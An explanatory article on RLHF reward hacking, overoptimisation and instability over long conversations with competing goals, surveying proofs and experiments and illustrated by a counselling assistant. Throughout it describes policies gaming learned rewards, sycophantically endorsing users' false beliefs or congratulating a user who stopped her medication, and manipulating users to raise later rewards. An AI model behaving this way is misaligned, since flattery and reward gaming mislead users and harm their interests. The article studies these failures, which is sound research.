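# Reward hacking and training instability when RLHF optimises long conversations with competing objectives

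## How preference training works for one reply and for a whole conversation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their replies. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The method turns many such choices into a numerical score, then adjusts the language model until its replies score well.

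The score only approximates what the developers want, and this leads to two kinds of failure. The model can find ways to score higher without giving better replies. Training can also break down, with updates that swing wildly or a model that stops producing usable answers. Both problems occur even when the model is trained on single replies. Chat assistants hold conversations of many turns and must balance goals that sometimes conflict. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the failures worse and about what causes them.

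Suppose a counselling assistant should comfort the user, be truthful and keep her safe over ten turns, where a turn is one message from the user and the assistant's reply. At turn three, the user says she feels much better and has stopped taking her antidepressants. Congratulating her would be comforting, but being truthful means telling her that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and a relapse. To keep her safe, the assistant should lead her to decide to call her doctor by turn ten, and a blunt warning at turn three may end the conversation before then.

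### From preference pairs to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of RLHF that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. A second model, the reward model, learned from these pairs to give any reply a numerical score. Finally, the team trained the language model to write replies that scored higher, using about 31,000 prompts without human labels.

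Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. Before the final stage of training, they freeze a copy of it as the *reference policy*, and the new policy should not move too far from this copy.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that dates from 1952:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

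Here r(y) is the score of reply y, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y to y′. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The training loss for each pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 if the preferred reply scores 1 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

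The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding five points to every reply's score changes no prediction, so a score of 4 means nothing by itself, and a rising reward curve shows only that the reward model scores the policy's replies higher than before. The formula also assumes a single hidden ranking of replies and treats disagreement between people as noise. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on most of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices with 72% accuracy and the choices of labellers left out of the training data with 70% accuracy.

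### What the policy maximises

Training for the highest score and nothing else would be the obvious next step. The standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, subtracts a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's replies y to prompts x. The second contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of replies under the policy π has moved from the distribution under the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own replies, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for replies like those it learned from, and because without it the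 policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, write the same trade-off as a constraint, maximising the score within a fixed amount of KL divergence.

The penalised objective has an exact ideal solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the counselling assistant had just two possible replies at turn three. The reference policy asks about the doctor 90% of the time and congratulates the user 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the congratulation one point higher. With β = 1, the share of congratulations rises from 10% to 23%. With β = 0.5 it reaches 45%, and with β = 0.1 it passes 99.9%. A smaller β means a weaker penalty,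 so if that one-point lead is a mistake, it does modest harm at β = 1 but decides almost every reply at β = 0.1.

Nobody can compute this solution directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula so that a model can learn from the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning is more common and approaches the solution by trial and error.

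### PPO and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates replies, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Scores have no natural zero, so "better" has to be measured against a baseline. The *advantage* of a reply is its score minus that baseline, and the two most common algorithms differ mainly in how they set the baseline.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, uses a second network, the critic, which learns to predict from the text so far how much reward is still to come. A reply that earns more than predicted has a positive advantage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, combined the advantage with a limit on each update, known as clipping. Once the probability of a sampled action has moved by more than a set fraction (20%, for instance) in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it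 further brings no gain. Clipping helps keep training stable. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with clipping. Without clipping or any other restraint it averaged −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random.

A critic for a language model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because the score arrives only at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The policy writes a group of replies to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and the group's mean score serves as the baseline. If four replies score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the mean is 2 and the advantages are −1, 0, 0 and +1. The original version then divides these by the standard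 deviation of the group's scores. Every token in a reply receives the same advantage. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt than PPO because the advantage depends entirely on how a reply compares with the others in its group.

### A conversation as a decision process

Ouyang and colleagues trained on one exchange at a time. The policy replies to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) treats a conversation as a series of decisions. The *state* is the dialogue so far, and the *action* is the assistant's next reply. The *transition* is the user's answer, which is added to the dialogue to form the next state. Ordinary RLHF is the special case with one turn.

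The developer controls only the assistant's side of the conversation. The assistant's reply at turn three affects what the user writes at turn four, and therefore which situations the assistant faces later. Training needs thousands of such conversations, so a language model called a user simulator normally writes the user's messages.

Shani and colleagues prove that a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy over a whole conversation equals the expected sum of the divergences at each turn. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.5 in each reply therefore has a divergence of 5 over ten replies, so a KL budget chosen for single replies is far tighter when it has to cover a conversation.

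Developers also have to choose the *horizon*, the number of turns whose outcomes count towards the reward for a reply. The arrangement that needs the least computation has the policy write one reply to a recorded history. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a clinical counselling model this way. They drew prompts from 10,000 samples of real conversations and used a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. For the user who has stopped her medication, the policy would receive the dialogue up to her message at turn three, write one reply, receive a score and stop. The horizon is a single turn, however long the recorded history is. The policy did not write the assistant's earlier replies, and the exchange ends before the user can respond to the new one.

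In live conversations with *turn-level rewards*, the policy talks to a user simulator and each reply is scored separately. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing users' emotions, takes these scores from the simulator, which updates the user's emotional state and attitude to the assistant after every reply. A reply that leaves the user less upset earns reward at once, however the conversation ends. The horizon is one turn if each reply is credited only with its own score, but it can extend to the end of the conversation if replies are also credited with later scores. In a second experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, the reward model scored each one given the conversation so far, and all the replies received the average score as their reward.

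A *conversation-level reward* is one score for the finished conversation. Shani and colleagues simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, had a language model choose the better of two complete lessons, and fitted a reward model to those choices. The counselling assistant would get its score after turn ten, and that score could depend on whether the user has decided to call her doctor. The training algorithm must then work out how much each of the ten replies contributed to the score, a problem called *credit assignment*.

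Standard GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a clumsy reply at turn three becomes more likely if a good reply at turn eight earns the whole conversation a high reward. *MICA* (2026), a study of training for emotional-support dialogues, points out that comparing replies turn by turn would require several continuations from the same point in the dialogue, so the number of conversations would grow exponentially with length. With 16 replies at each point, ten turns would take about a trillion conversations. PPO's critic avoids this growth, but its prediction errors can build up over a long conversation.

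### Several goals in one number

Comfort, truthfulness and safety are different things to measure, and a developer can give each its own reward. The algorithms above need a single number, though, and the usual way to get one is a *weighted sum*:

R = w₁ · comfort + w₂ · truthfulness + w₃ · safety

The developer fixes the weights before training. Small changes in them can reverse which reply wins, as invented scores for the two replies at turn three illustrate:

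| Reply at turn three | Comfort | Truthfulness | Safety | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congratulates the user on stopping | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Asks whether her doctor knows | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from truthfulness to comfort gives the congratulation a higher reward than the other reply. The congratulation is an example of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interest.

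Using a single reward model for overall quality still requires a choice about how to weigh competing goals. Ouyang and colleagues found that their criteria could conflict, for example when a user asks for something harmful. They had labellers put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The labellers were still making trade-offs, but nobody could tell from their judgements how much weight each goal received. In a conversation there are more scores to combine, since scoring three goals on each of ten turns gives thirty scores that must be reduced to one. Researchers disagree about whether combining the scores itself causes failures.

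### Reward hacking, overoptimisation and instability

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward score in ways that do not improve true quality, or that lower it. True quality is what the developers want. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they use a stronger model, a benchmark or human judges as a stand-in.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and illustrated it with a cleaning robot. The robot's owner values three clean rooms equally, but the reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone therefore scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which the owner would prefer. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom can't be hacked in this example, because the one room it omits is never worth more to the owner than a room it counts. But if policies may act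 at random, as language models do when they sample their replies, any reward that ranks policies differently from the true goal can be hacked, apart from trivial cases in which one of the two is constant. The proof shows only that hacking is possible, so experiments are needed to find out whether training leads to it.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which a policy is hacking only if its true reward falls below that of the policy it started from. This excludes a run that improves a great deal and then loses half the gain, which the broader definition can include. The broader definition suits conversations better because a developer also wants to know about that loss.

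*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training at which the reward score still rises while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and found that quality first improves and later declines as the policy moves away from its starting point. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. Lambert explains in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, that an overoptimised policy has become better at earning the reward, even on new prompts, and that the problem is what the reward measures. Hacking can begin before overoptimisation, since a policy may pick up a bad habit while its replies are still getting better on average.

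*Training instability* means that training becomes erratic or collapses, for example through exploding updates, less varied replies or a falling reward. It can occur with or without reward hacking.

Baldo and colleagues' single-reply counselling run shows reward hacking that an engineer would have missed by watching only the reward curve. The reward score climbed steadily over 200 steps, but the model's score on MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Scores from two other judge models also fell from their peaks. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and a counsellor who opens most replies that way sounds like a machine.

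*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports the reverse case, from training Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on a question-answering task. In one run, the model's accuracy and its reward for correct formatting both fell to zero, while the training loss and the raw size of the updates spiked. A policy that is exploiting its reward does not drive that reward to zero. A second run with the same random seeds did not collapse, so a flaw in the reward is an unlikely explanation.

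Numerical differences are one possible cause of such accidents. The software that generates replies and the software that computes updates can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical model weights. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared training with and without this mismatch and found that the mismatch alone can trigger a collapse. Training can also stall without any spike. *CIGPO* (2026) reports a GRPO run on multi-turn question answering in which every reply in every group eventually broke the format rules and received the same penalty. All the advantages were then zero, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

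Reward hacking and instability sometimes occur together. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model on creative writing, the reward score kept rising, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

### Five diagnoses

Researchers have proposed five explanations of why these failures occur, and why long conversations with competing goals might make them worse:

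- The learned reward contains errors, and a policy that trains hard enough against it will find them.
- Scoring one reply at a time favours whatever looks good immediately, at the expense of where the conversation is going.
- Longer horizons make the user's later reactions part of the reward, so that manipulating the user becomes a way of earning it.
- Adding competing objectives into one score lets the policy pay for a loss on one goal with an easier gain on another.
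- Long conversations give noisy evidence about which reply mattered, and the training algorithm turns that noise into erratic updates.

More than one of these views can be true of the same system, and many researchers hold several. For instance, a reward model that overrates warmth will do more damage if comfort has a large weight, and still more if a grateful message from the user at turn ten adds to the score.

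## The case that errors in the learned reward are the root cause

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong. One view is that these errors are the root cause of reward hacking, and that long conversations matter mainly because they take the policy further from the replies people compared.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the broadest version of this case in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that people's goals have many dimensions and that a reward has to compress them into one number, so replies that differ in ways people care about can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one might both earn full marks, and the fabricated one is easier to write. They conclude that optimising such a compressed signal inevitably leads to reward hacking. Their argument is hard to test because almost any failure can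 count as information lost in compression. Researchers can measure whether the narrower claim holds, that mistakes made in learning the reward are enough to cause the problem.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Asking people to judge quality at every stage of training is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's replies with both that proxy and the gold model.

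They optimised with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n replies and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy, but the chosen replies follow a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 5.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural) for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

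With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the gain in gold score over the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b · log d)

The team fitted a and b to the data separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, for example, quality peaks at 4 nats with a gain of 1 and returns to its starting level at 16 nats. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL values are not directly comparable between the two methods.

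Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for them. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then used it to predict results for n up to 60,000.

In the experiments, one bad answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" received a high proxy score. Among ten replies, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, the top-scoring reply described a tornado as swirling air full of sharp debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

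The team then varied the conditions:

| What changed | Effect on the gold score |
|---|---|
| Larger reward model | Higher peak. The number b, which controls the decline, shrank smoothly with size |
| More preference data | Almost no benefit below about 2,000 comparisons, where reward models did little better than chance, then steady improvement |
| Larger policy (6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion) | Better replies from the start and less to gain, but a peak at almost the same KL divergence |
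| KL penalty | The score settled earlier, but was no higher at any given KL divergence |

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the scores would not cause the fall. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing replies with high proxy scores would then select partly for noise, so the gold score would rise by only half a point, on average, for each extra point of proxy score, but it would not fall.

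The experiment isolates learning errors well. It used single replies and a single score, and no user could react to what the policy wrote. The labels contained no noise, and best-of-n sampling does not train the policy, so there was no training to become unstable. Quality still peaked and then fell. Errors in the learned reward are therefore enough to cause overoptimisation, but the experiment does not show that they are the main cause in long conversations.

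The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people, because it can score a wrong answer above the right one. Of 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy gave its highest score to one about potholes that damage passing vehicles, and the gold model scored this above the correct answer, "A sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

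In their runs, the KL penalty worked like stopping the training early, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. This result is awkward for developers who rely on the penalty to prevent reward hacking. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers an explanation: the penalty limits how far the policy can move, but within that limit the policy still maximises a faulty score. The paper also notes that some recent large training runs have dropped the penalty. One of them used fixed rules to reward reasoning, so there was no learned score whose errors the policy could exploit.

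### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. Their theory treats the problem as choosing the best of many candidate replies, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K, and a fraction p of all replies is relevant to any one prompt. The average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed:

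σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If K is small, the policy has to stay too close to its starting point to concentrate on rare, excellent replies. The developer also doesn't know which replies are excellent when M is small, because M comparisons involve at most 2M replies. Only about 2pM of those suit the prompt, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average.

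In practice, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M, so each tenfold increase in M supports about 2.3 more nats. Returns diminish very quickly. If the gain grows as √(log M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

To test this, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached on 128 new prompts. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish it from √(log M), but √(log M) fitted better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

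The law warrants caution because the gold scores were not normally distributed on the four prompts the team examined. The team also selected or reweighted replies from a fixed policy instead of training one, and has yet to test the law on human preferences.

Their formula levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues' curves turn down. This may be because the proof assumes that the reward model gives each reply its expected true reward, given the comparisons. A reply that nobody compared then gets an average score, so a policy never loses true quality on average by maximising these scores. Real reward models can give very high scores to unfamiliar replies, so the decline probably comes from overconfidence as well as missing data.

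Neither team studied conversations. If the same law held for them, 300,000 comparisons would support a total KL divergence of at most about 12.6 nats. Because the divergence adds up over turns, a conversation with ten replies could average only about 1.3 nats per reply. Fewer of the comparisons would probably be relevant, since two long conversations have less in common than two short questions.

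### Which habits training amplifies

A falling gold score does not tell a developer which bad habits are spreading. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a formula that does. Let g measure some habit, for example by being 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. Let s be the strength of optimisation, which is 1/β in the standard objective. For the ideal solution of that objective, the habit changes by:

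change in average g = Cov(g, e^(s·r)) / E[e^(s·r)]

The covariance and the average are both taken over the reference policy's replies. So training makes a habit more common exactly when replies with that habit tend to have a higher exponentiated reward before training.

Suppose 30% of the reference policy's replies endorse a false belief. The reward model gives agreement 1.0 and correction 0.5, and the strength of optimisation is 2. Each agreeing reply then has a weight of e^2, or about 7.39, and each correcting reply a weight of e^1, or about 2.72. The new share of agreement is:

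(0.3 × 7.39) / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72) ≈ 0.54

The share rises from 30% to 54%, although the reward model's preference for agreement is modest. The share rises less when the model is confident of the facts, because few of its replies endorse the belief to begin with. If only 1% of replies had endorsed it, a strength of 2 would raise the share to just 2.7%.

Average scores can mislead when optimisation is strong, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. If every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 3, agreement averages only 0.3. At an optimisation strength of 0.5, agreement's share of replies falls from 30% to 26%, but at a strength of 2 it rises to about 70%. A developer who had compared the averages, or stopped after a short trial run, would have expected agreement to become less common.

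Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored the replies with three public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer with "Are you sure?", which is weak evidence that an earlier disagreement in the conversation makes the problem worse.

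The team then used best-of-n sampling with a different model. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, choosing from more replies made the answers more sycophantic, and on the other prompts it made them less so, as the theory predicts. After PPO training, the model was also more sycophantic than before.

These tests are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The agreeing and correcting replies came from different instructions, so the reward scores may partly reflect an encouraging tone rather than agreement. The theorem also describes a policy that has reached the exact optimum, which PPO only approximates.

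### Can an imperfect reward be safe?

Skalse and colleagues call an imperfect reward *unhackable* if it is safe to optimise. They prove that almost none exist when policies may act at random, so developers cannot count on finding one.

A simple version of the proof works by mixing policies. Suppose the proxy and the true reward both give the best counselling policy 1 and the worst 0. A third policy, warm but evasive, has a true value of 0.4 and a proxy value of 0.6. A policy that follows either the best or the worst policy, chosen by a coin toss before each conversation, averages 0.5 on both rewards. The evasive policy therefore ranks above the coin-toss policy on the proxy but below it on the true reward. Such a mixture exists whenever the two rewards give a policy different values on this scale, however small the difference.

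Looking only at policies that already score close to the maximum does not help, because the theorem covers them too. For a fixed, finite list of policies, however, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that the policies' behaviour varies in more than one dimension. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) states this condition in corrected form. The result applies to a developer choosing between five finished models, but not to training, which adjusts probabilities continuously and so is not limited to a finite list. Even for the five models, a reward model fitted to people's choices may not be an unhackable proxy.

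*Correlated Proxies* argues that the definition is far too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues partly agree. A proxy counts as hackable even if it is wrong only about policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Its proxy reward would be low and its true value high, but nobody needs to worry about training missing this behaviour.

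The damage from reward hacking depends partly on how extreme the errors in the learned reward can be. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as true quality plus an error, and ask whether a KL penalty can limit the damage from the error. Their answer depends on whether the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than any exponential as the errors grow.

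Suppose that errors larger than t in the learned reward occur with probability 1/t³, so errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion replies. A policy that produces them once in a thousand replies, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by more than a point with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. A policy that produces errors above a million once in a million replies raises its score by at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. The KL penalty therefore has almost no effect, and the replies are no better than before. If the probability instead fell exponentially, as e^(−t), the first policy would have a divergence of about 1 nat.

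By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, as long as quality has no upper limit. In the two open reward models they examined, scores mostly looked light-tailed. An automated search found odd strings of tokens with higher scores, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write them. Using the best string in 1% of replies would have increased the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

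Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which errors of this harmless kind should not cause. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors are related to quality. In one of their examples, the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad replies but erratic about average ones. Its errors cancel out at every level of quality, yet nearly all the highest scores go to average replies that it overrates by chance, so a policy that optimises hard ends up with average quality. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

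Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large increases in the probability of rare replies. In the example with 1/t³, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 6.9 for errors above 1,000 and 13.8 for errors above a million, so the penalty is larger for more extreme errors. This limits the damage but doesn't correct any of the scores.

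All these proofs concern which policies exist or would be optimal, but training may never reach those policies. Real reward models also accept inputs of limited length, so their scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. They can only resemble a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters.

### When people prefer the wrong answer

The most serious objection to this diagnosis is that a reward model can learn people's preferences perfectly and still reward the wrong thing. Shapira and colleagues prove that if a reward model has unlimited data and capacity and is fitted to choices that follow the Bradley-Terry formula, its average score gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement. A perfect fit would give the worked example's gap of 0.5 if raters chose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. In that case the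 reward model has no error, but training still raises the share of replies that endorse the false belief from 30% to 54%.

Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons without causing this, because the scores also reflect how lopsided the choices are. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average score is slightly lower than that of correction.

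Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, as when users rate a chatbot's answers to their own questions. After a 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI likewise explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

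Those who see reward errors as the root cause could fairly count biased preferences as errors too, since the developer wanted truthful replies. But this groups together two problems with different remedies. More data and larger reward models reduce mistakes in learning the raters' preferences, but they don't correct bias in those preferences and may reproduce it more accurately.

The experiments give some evidence of both problems. In Gao and colleagues' study, where the labels were correct by definition, overoptimisation was less severe with larger reward models. In Shapira and colleagues' study, the reward favoured agreement on a similar share of prompts for reward models with 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Those three models also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but similar shares are what we would expect if the preference for agreement came from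 the raters.

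## The case for rewarding whole conversations instead of single replies

Some researchers think that training on scores for single replies would go wrong even if raters judged every reply fairly and the reward model learned their judgements without error, because a reply's score doesn't reflect what the reply leads to. A direct answer or a comforting remark looks good immediately, whereas the benefit of a question or an unwelcome truth may only appear several turns later. On this view, turn-level rewards teach assistants to guess or soothe when a question or an unwelcome truth would help the user more, and the remedy is to reward the whole conversation.

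### What a turn-level reward leaves out

Shani and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information it needs to answer well. Users normally want a direct answer, but here asking for more details might serve them better. A rater can't tell which is better without seeing how the user responds and how the chatbot uses the reply. The same problem arises in negotiation, where a seller's high opening price may look like a mistake until it leads to a better sale.

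Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, and a rater scores a confident answer 0.7 and a clarifying question 0.4. A conversation that begins with the question scores 0.9 overall. One that begins with a guess scores 0.9 if the guess is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.6. Asking therefore scores 0.3 higher than guessing over the whole conversation, even though the rater scored it 0.3 lower as a single reply. Collecting more ratings of single replies would not help, because they contain no information about the later turns.

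*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a case like this in a programming task. A simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One model wrote the code immediately and, without asking, made it convert the text to lower case and drop common words, so the final solution was wrong. Another model first asked what the user needed. A judge that scored only the helpfulness of each reply preferred the code. Both replies scored zero for task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no solution yet. When the researchers simulated the next two or three turns before scoring, the question scored far higher than the code.

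Adding up the scores for all the replies may not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues describe an assistant that drafts a good introduction to an article and later a good conclusion. Each earns a high score, but the two may not fit together. Many benchmarks would also miss such failures. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static tests, which supply a fixed dialogue history and score the next reply, from interactive tests, in which the reply changes what the user writes next. Only an interactive test can show whether a clarifying question was worth asking.

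Soothing is harder to detect than guessing because each reply may be harmless on its own. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, imagine a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. It is reasonable to answer once that the other person is probably just busy. Repeated over several weeks, the same answer can help the user put off facing the situation honestly, but raters who judge each reply separately would not penalise it.

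### Comparing finished conversations

Shani and colleagues' algorithm, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), learns from comparisons between complete conversations. Its preference model takes two finished conversations and outputs the probability that a rater would prefer the first. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward score, this model can represent raters who prefer lesson A to B, B to C and C to A. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, after allowing for a KL penalty.

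Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy holds two conversations from the same starting point.
2. The preference model estimates which one a rater would prefer.
3. A critic learns to predict, from the dialogue so far, how likely the finished conversation is to beat another by the current policy, less any KL penalties still to come.
4. Replies that raise this prediction become more likely, and replies that lower it become less likely.

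If the predicted chance of winning is 50% before the reply at turn three and 62% after it, the reply's advantage is about 0.12, even though the comparison came only at the end. In theory, each update has this form:

π_new(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(αη) · π_old(y|x)^(1 − αη) · exp(η · Q(x, y))

Here x is the dialogue so far and y is a possible reply. Q(x, y) is the expected chance of winning if the conversation continues with y, minus the KL penalties. η sets the size of the update, and α sets how strongly the reference policy pulls the new policy back. Shani and colleagues prove that these updates converge to the equilibrium. They also bound the remaining KL divergence, and the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates. The proof assumes that the policy can adjust its probabilities separately for every possible dialogue. A language model can't do this, and the version they ran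 also omits the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one.

They tested MTPO on Education Dialogue, their simulated lessons on topics such as photosynthesis. The teacher doesn't know how the student likes to learn. A student who prefers hands-on activities might become anxious or rude during a lecture, so finding out early helps the teacher. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote example lessons of roughly 10 to 15 turns, which the team used to train small T5 models to play both roles.

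For the main single-turn baseline, Gemini saw an unfinished lesson with two possible next replies and chose the one it expected to lead to a better lesson. For conversation-level training, it compared two finished lessons. It also judged the results, over 1,000 lessons per comparison:

| Comparison | Win rate, 770 million parameters | Win rate, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation-level RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
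| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72% | at least 93% |
| MTPO against conversation-level RLHF | 71% | 86% |

The MTPO results come from a variant that generates its training lessons with a mixture of the current and reference policies. Only the first row compares two ordinary RLHF methods, and in that row conversation-level feedback helped the smaller model a little and the larger model a lot.

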